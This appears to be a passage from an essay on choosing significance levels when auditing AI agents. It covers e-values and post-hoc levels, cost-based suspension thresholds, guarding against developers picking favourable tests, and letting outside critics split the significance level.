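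Hemerik and Koning point out that nobody can have picked a single standard significance level to suit a particular result. This seems the best defence of the convention. The evidence gives no reason to choose exactly 0.05, and often the costs don't either, but a shared level protects against the most damaging kind of arbitrariness. Auditors who set their levels by cost lose that protection because they could adjust the costs to suit the log, so they should publish the costs before the first run.

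Hemerik and Koning suggest registering the level in advance, using Bayesian methods or using e-values. E-values work because the expected stake is at most $1 if the null is true. An auditor may then pick any level after seeing the stake, provided they reject at level α only if the stake is at least 1/α dollars. If each rejection scores 1/α and anything else scores 0, the score never exceeds the stake, so the expected score under the null is at most 1 however the auditor picks the level. Koning (2023) proves in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* that the p-values with this property are exactly those for which 1/p is an e-value.

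For instance, the auditor who bet on a failure rate of 5% turned $1 into about $62 after seeing five failures in 100 runs. The auditor can claim a significance level of 0.017 without having chosen it beforehand, but can't claim one as low as the ordinary p-value of 0.0034.

According to *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025), the guarantee also differs in that it limits expected losses, not the probability of error. Suppose wrongly suspending the agent would cost $20,000, and the company is willing to lose $1,000 on average through false alarms. The auditor should then suspend the agent when the stake reaches $20. Before the audit ends, a hospital starts relying on the agent, and the cost of a wrong suspension rises to $60,000. The auditor can raise the threshold to $60 and still keep the average loss within $1,000. A stake of $62 would be enough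 to suspend the agent at either cost.

This remedy also involves a choice. Koning averages the ratio between actual and stated error rates, but says there are other options. He shows that requiring the ratio never to exceed 1, which might seem safer, would leave no useful tests. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* also says there may be other definitions. Bayesians can change the costs after seeing the data without this remedy, but Chugg and colleagues note that they then have no guarantee about false rejections that holds whatever the prior.

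### When the developer chooses the test

A developer who fixes the test in advance can't fit it to the result, but can still choose a test that the system will pass, such as the 20-run test. The developer could also count something that the agent does well, or pick tasks on which private trials found no failures. "In advance" therefore has to mean before the developer has tried the system on similar tasks, and outsiders can rarely check that.

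How much a weak test helps the developer depends on the null. If the null is that the agent's failure rate is at most 1%, a weak test seldom rejects it and the agent passes. If the null is that the rate is 1% or more, the developer has to reject it for the agent to pass. Twenty runs are too few to do this at the 0.05 level, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would complete them all without a failure 82% of the time. This gives the developer a reason to pick a powerful test, and the level limits the probability of wrongly certifying the agent whichever valid test the developer picks. This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever chooses the test. Someone other than the developer should still draw the tasks, since the conclusion covers only the kind of task in the sample.

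Tetenov uses the developer's self-interest to set the level. In his model, a company knows whether its product is any good, pays for a trial and profits if a regulator approves the product. A worthless product wins approval with a probability no higher than the level. So if the level is no higher than

cost of the trial / profit from approval,

a company can't expect to gain by testing a worthless product, and trying repeatedly doesn't help. For an average drug, he puts the cost of final-stage trials at $119.2 million and the profit at $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, it is 2.7%.

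This gives a reason for choosing a particular level that doesn't depend on taste. For AI, that level could be very strict. If an audit cost $1 million and approval was worth $1 billion, the level would have to be 0.1%, and rejecting a failure rate of 1% or more would take 688 clean runs. The simplest version of the model may not fit, because a developer often doesn't know whether its own system is safe. Tetenov shows that the same level still works when a company is uncertain, but only under further assumptions.

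Publishing the test and the full log lets outsiders correct for the developer's choices. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi did something like this in 2026 with the power of published evaluations. Publishing the tasks before the test is riskier, because the developer could train the system on them. An auditor can instead first publish the procedure and a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks, then release the tasks after the test so that anyone can check that they weren't changed.

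Outsiders who only review a finished report, as METR did with Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6, have less influence because the developer has already framed the argument. Critics could do more if they proposed tests before the audit. Suppose ten critics split a 0.05 significance level equally, so that each tests at 0.005 the claim that no sizeable group of tasks has a failure rate above 3%. One suspects that the agent does badly on contracts in Portuguese and asks for 100 of them. That critic's test needs nine failures to reject the claim, instead of the seven needed at 0.05. If the agent fails on 10% of these contracts, the chance of rejecting the claim falls from 0.88 to 0.68. That seems a reasonable loss in exchange for nine other chances to find a fault that the developer hadn't considered.

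Critics also have interests, and some may be competitors, but they have less room to abuse the choice than a developer does. If the claim is true and the test is valid, even a hostile critic's test rejects the claim with probability at most 0.005. The audit needs a rule against flooding, because a critic who proposed hundreds of tests would otherwise take most of the significance level from everyone else. Dividing the level among critics rather than among tests would solve this. A critic who wanted to run 50 tests would then have to run each at a level of 0.0001.
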